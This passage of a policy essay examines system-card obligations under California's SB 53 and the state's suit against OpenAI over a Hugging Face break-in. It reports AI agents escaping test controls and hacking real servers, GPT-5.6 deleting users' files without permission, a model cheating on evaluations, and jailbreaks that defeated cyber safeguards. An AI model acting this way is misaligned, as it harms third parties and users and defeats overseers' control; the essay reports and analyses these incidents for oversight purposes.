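| Safety scores for Grok 4.5 | | All unchanged |

The CyberGym correction makes the comparison fairer, because the first version compared Grok 4.5 without its safeguards to a rival model that was refusing the tasks. The new DeepSearchQA figures look like a mistake, because for both Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 they are identical to the scores on RelBench, an unrelated test of predictions from databases.

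The change to the biology and chemistry tests is the most important for safety. Both versions give the same scores, 90.9% and 87.3%, but they differ on whether safeguards were on during the tests. If they were on, refusals could have lowered the scores, which would then be only a lower bound on what the model knows, while scores with safeguards off would be closer to its real knowledge. xAI probably ran the tests once and misdescribed them in the first version, but it did not point out the correction, so a reader who had saved that version would not know to look for it.

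It is unclear whether xAI published a separate system card for Grok 4.6, which followed in August. If it did not, the company would have to argue in its defense that Grok 4.6 was not a substantial modification under xAI's own framework. xAI introduced Grok 4.5 as the first release of a new model family, but a card for Grok 4.5 does not show how Grok 4.6 scored.

### Which breach is easiest to prove

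Each launch has one main alleged fault.

| Launch | Alleged fault | What the state would have to prove | The company's best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Late | SB 53 covers the model, and no adequate report was public on July 8 | The required items were on another page, or the model is below the computing threshold |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra | Incomplete | OpenAI had to assign tiers and include them in its public results | Tiers apply only "where appropriate and practicable", and the cards give equivalent ratings |
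| GPT-5.3-Codex | Inconsistent with the company's own policy | The framework required the extra safeguards, and OpenAI released the model without them | The rule applies only to models with long-range autonomy |

The categories overlap. A card without tiers is also inconsistent with OpenAI's policy if the policy requires tiers, and the Grok 4.5 card was both late and incomplete.

Lateness is the easiest fault to prove. Proving it takes only the model's release date, the date its system card was published, and the amount of computing used to train it. Nobody has to interpret a framework or judge how dangerous the model is. Outsiders cannot see the computing figure, but the attorney general can demand it.

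The evidence for **incompleteness** is already public, since none of the three OpenAI cards states a tier. The difficult questions are legal. A court would have to decide how much the hedges excuse and whether "Critical" under one framework can stand in for "Tier 3" under another. Loss of control would be the state's best ground, because no rating in the cards could stand in for a loss-of-control tier.

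An **inconsistency** claim is the hardest to prove. To win on GPT-5.3-Codex, the state would have to convince a court that its reading of the framework is correct, find out which safeguards OpenAI was running in February, and perhaps prove that the model had an ability that OpenAI itself cannot measure definitively. Sincerity would protect OpenAI only in part, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but not a failure to follow the framework.

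A late card is an easier breach to prove than missing protections against a deceptive model, but a less serious one. The late card deprived readers of information for six days, while the missing protections could in principle contribute to a disaster. Because the penalty depends on severity, the case over the late card would probably bring a small fine. It could still be worth bringing, because a ruling on Grok 4.5 would establish that the deadline means launch day, and every later developer could understand the ruling without hiring an expert in AI autonomy.

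### What the attorney general has done

Attorney General Rob Bonta's public action has been about the Hugging Face break-in. In September his office announced a formal investigation of that incident, and on September 30 it served OpenAI with a subpoena. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) distinguishes this investigation from the office's broader monitoring of the AI industry's compliance with California law. The disputes over system cards would fall under that monitoring, if the office is pursuing them at all.

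On November 16, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law on its cover, but not SB 53. The omission is consistent with the facts, since OpenAI owed no launch report on unreleased models.

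The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and of failing to follow "its own internal policies". The last charge resembles the Midas Project's, but concerns how OpenAI ran its experiments rather than what it published at a launch.

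One allegation concerns disclosure. According to Xinhua, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, proving that a company broke its own framework could take a long time even for an office with subpoena power, because the proof depends on internal records.

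OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what happened, including by publishing technical and independent reports. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account of the subpoenas.

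The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of about 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total would be far larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who relied on a misleading statement. The Unfair Competition Law also covers "unlawful" business practices in general, so the state could in principle use it to pursue a breach of SB 53.

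Private groups cannot seek SB 53's penalties, but some have sued under the same older law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated four days before the state's suit, is a joint action with Public Citizen and two other organizations against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The groups argue that the developers cannot reliably control their systems and must be stopped. Their case, like Bonta's, starts from what AI agents did to other people's computers. As of early December, California had announced no penalty, lawsuit or formal finding over the system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The attorney general's office does not comment on possible investigations, so the lack of an announcement does not mean the companies have been cleared.

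## What outsiders gain from a card on launch day

Suppose a court rules that xAI published the Grok 4.5 card six days late. The ruling would settle what the law requires but not whether anyone lost much by the delay. The case for publishing by launch day rests on three claims:

1. Outsiders bear a model's risks from the first day people can use it.
2. A card gives them information that they need and could not otherwise get in time.
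3. A deadline makes the company finish its tests before release.

The first two claims depend on each other, because exposed people gain little from information they already have or would ignore. If the third claim is true, a deadline protects people even when nobody reads the card.

Once anyone can sign up for a model, it can put even people who aren't customers at risk. A hospital that never buys the model still has to fend off attackers who use it. Staged releases leave some time to warn people beforehand. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, and to the public on July 9. Because OpenAI published a card for the preview, the public could read about the model's hacking skills and safeguards before they could use it.

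### Who reads cards

The largest study of cards and their effects covers an older, simpler kind of card. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined nearly 75,000 models that developers had shared on Hugging Face by October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those models drew 90.5% of all downloads. That could mean that established developers write more cards and also attract more users, so the team ran an experiment. A Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, spending about 40 minutes on each. Between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, downloads of these models rose moderately relative to those of 92 similar models that the team left alone.

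So some people probably look at cards when they choose a model. The experiment doesn't show that they heed warnings, because Hugging Face cards also explain what a model is for and how to run it. Most cards contained few warnings. Only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation, while 74% had one on training.

*Interactive Model Cards* (2022) quotes a practitioner who said that some people read all the documentation and others turn to it only when "they run into a challenge". The second group gets no advance warning from a card, but they need it to be available when a problem arises, which may be on launch day.

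OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns on its first page that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, though it still did so rarely. The card also reports a test of whether a model can do a task without overwriting changes and data that testers have put in its way. The score for avoiding this fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the cheapest version, Luna, scored 0.73. OpenAI described Sol's score as slightly lower, but if the score is a success rate, failures rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about two-fifths.

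Several users then reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files without permission, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. An OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. Anyone who read the card on July 9 had a reason to make backups and require confirmation before deletions, but the users who lost files had either not read it or not acted on it.

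The use of cards is easiest to document among journalists and watchdog groups. The Midas Project found the missing risk tiers by reading OpenAI's cards, and Mowshowitz publishes long commentaries that save other people from having to read the cards themselves. There is less evidence that regulators rely on cards. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, but over a break-in rather than anything in a card.

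### When outsiders cannot run the test

Cards are most valuable when outsiders can't test the product themselves. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) discusses a card that OpenAI published in November 2026 for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Technology companies, governments and child-safety groups use such tools to filter uploads, rank reports and identify victims. They need to know how often a tool fails so they can decide where to set its threshold and when a person should check the result. But possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so few of them could build a test set. OpenAI used restricted data from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

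OpenAI disclosed in the card that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. An organization that knew this from the start could send more borderline images to human reviewers and so miss fewer children than one that learned it six months later.

The writers have long favored such documents, and one of them, Margaret Mitchell, led the team that proposed model cards in 2018. The card was only about a week old when they wrote, so the uses they describe are predictions. They point out that fear of criticism or liability keeps companies from publishing. Since other makers of these classifiers publish no cards, nobody can tell whether their products have the same gap, and only OpenAI has to answer for it.

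Similarly, few customers have the staff, laboratory or permission to test whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen.

### What users find without a card

Users discovered within days, without needing a card, that Grok 4 would explain how to make nerve agents and that GPT-4o had begun to flatter them. SplxAI found GPT-4.1's weaknesses within weeks. Millions of people try things that no test team would think of, and most of them have no stake in the launch. A company reports only on what it chose to test. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests, so a card listing the results would have falsely reassured readers, which may be worse than publishing no card.

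This objection is largely correct for flaws that show up in ordinary conversation. It is weaker for what only the developer can see, such as how a model performs with its safeguards removed or how it has behaved during months of staff use. No user could have worked out that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed Google's warning threshold for cyberattacks. The first person to find a flaw may also exploit it quietly.

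A developer can reduce the risk of false reassurance by reporting its failures and the tests it did not run. For example, OpenAI reported in the GPT-5.6 card that the UK AI Security Institute had broken the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing and expected further testing to turn up more jailbreaks.

### Does a deadline finish the tests?

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is dated April 23. Before the launch, the UK institute spent six hours developing a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. OpenAI had a card ready, but the most important check on its safeguards was unfinished. A deadline can even make testing worse if the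 company rushes to meet it, as o3's testers said OpenAI had done.

GPT-5.6's safeguards got more testing before launch. Four private firms began attacking them on June 3, more than a month before the public launch, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found. The best jailbreak from OpenAI's own automated search completed 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and none after the fixes. The card's deadline probably contributed little to this, because OpenAI's safety framework already required strong safeguards and the US government had asked for a limited release. In August, OpenAI held back Astra because of test results, not an unfinished card. Early tests suggested that the model might reach the top tier for hacking, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers' requests far less often* (2026).

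The third claim therefore needs a weaker form. A deadline makes a company commit itself in writing before it knows what the public will find, but it does not make the company finish its tests. A launch-day card is thus partly a prediction that readers can hold the company to. Had xAI published Grok 4's 0% failure rate on harmful queries in July instead of six weeks later, users could have compared that figure with their own experience the same week.

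### Private testing by governments

Unlike a card's readers, a government institute can test a model before release, draw on secret intelligence and examine details that would help attackers. OpenAI gave the British testers the exact wording of its policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and live feedback on whether the filters had flagged a request. The testers' speed therefore overstates how easily ordinary attackers, who have none of this information, could succeed. The testers' reports led OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before the model's public release.

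The public learned about this work mostly from OpenAI's card. The institute (AISI) has blog posts about GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, but through late October it had none with GPT-5.6 in the title. The GPT-5.5 post came within two weeks of that model's card, and the Astra post came several weeks after Astra's launch. AISI also publishes a report on trends, in which it says it has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. In one comparison of two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the second for certain requests. Such figures help governments plan, but a customer choosing a model on launch day needs results for that model.

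The United States went further in 2026 but published less. On June 2 President Trump signed an order for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would share their strongest models with the government before release. Just Security notes that the order rules out mandatory licensing, and *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that the review period is 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models off the market temporarily. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the threat of such controls made the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the sequence of events supports its point. Two weeks after the export controls, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected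 partners at the government's request, and launched it publicly only after officials reportedly approved.

The limited release gave OpenAI 13 more days to test and fix its safeguards, which no system card could have done. But the public cannot see what the government looked for. Officials finalized the testing framework in August and had not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text. In November the administration declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

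In June officials also told the government's own testers, a small Commerce Department unit called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause public reports on their model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Senator Budd's office (2026) published the Republican senator's request that the center's research be released where possible. In August Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) posted Representative Ro Khanna's questions about why officials had blocked the reports.

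By November the center, under a new name, had no permanent leader and informally reported to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Government testing doesn't have to be secret. American regulators crash new cars into walls and share the data with the public, according to the same article.

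### Independent reports and updated pages

Evaluators can publish findings that a company would rather not emphasize, as METR did when it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. But they usually need the company's help, and thorough work takes time. METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in on August 26, 36 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the break-in.

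Updated pages can cover changes made to a model after its launch-day card is published. OpenAI opened its hub of safety scores in 2025. It also issued a supplement to the GPT-5.6 card, *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, after changing the version of Sol in ChatGPT. The supplement covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and simulated conversations about mental health, with separate results for users under 18. This is better documentation than any GPT-4o update received, but readers still need the original card as a baseline.

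| Source | What the public gets | When | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer's results, including tests without safeguards | Launch day, if the developer is punctual | The developer chooses the tests |
| British government testing | Stronger safeguards and some findings | Fixes before launch; findings in the card or weeks later | Depends on access that companies grant |
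| American government testing | Possible delays or limits on release, but few findings | Before launch | Outsiders cannot check the reasons |
| Independent evaluators | Findings from people with less stake in the launch | Around launch or weeks later | Depends on access and covers fewer topics |
| Updated results pages | Scores for newer versions | After launch | Mostly tests that are easy to repeat |
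| Users' own tests | Flaws that show up in use | Within days | Somebody has to run into the flaw first |

Of these, only the card is due on launch day and also covers what the model can do without its safeguards. The public also learned about the British testing of GPT-5.6 from the card, so private testing would have been a poor substitute for it if OpenAI had published nothing.

### Harm before there is a launch

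Launch day is too late to warn people about some risks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training found a way onto the internet on May 26, 2026, despite controls meant to prevent it. In July, agents undergoing security tests broke into Hugging Face. A research model did most of the damage, and OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release that model, so the model would never have had a launch-day card. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, but OpenAI had published its card days before the break-in.

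Hugging Face had not chosen to bear this risk. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of its servers, and that Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also broke into real systems during tests before release. Outside testing can cause trouble too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two testing partners had seen its models act beyond the limits of their tests, and the UK institute reported that agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had targeted real people and organizations.

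These cases show that the first claim dates the risk too late, because a model can expose outsiders to risk before anyone outside the company can use it. That is a reason to add earlier reports while keeping the launch-day card. A company could report when staff begin to use a powerful model widely, when a test result crosses a threshold, or when a model escapes its controls. These reports might go privately to a regulator, since announcing a dangerous unreleased model could encourage people to try to steal it.

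*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to state officials, the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A duty to report escapes might have alerted the state more than six weeks before the attack, but only if the right people at OpenAI had recognized what was happening. One team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious it was.
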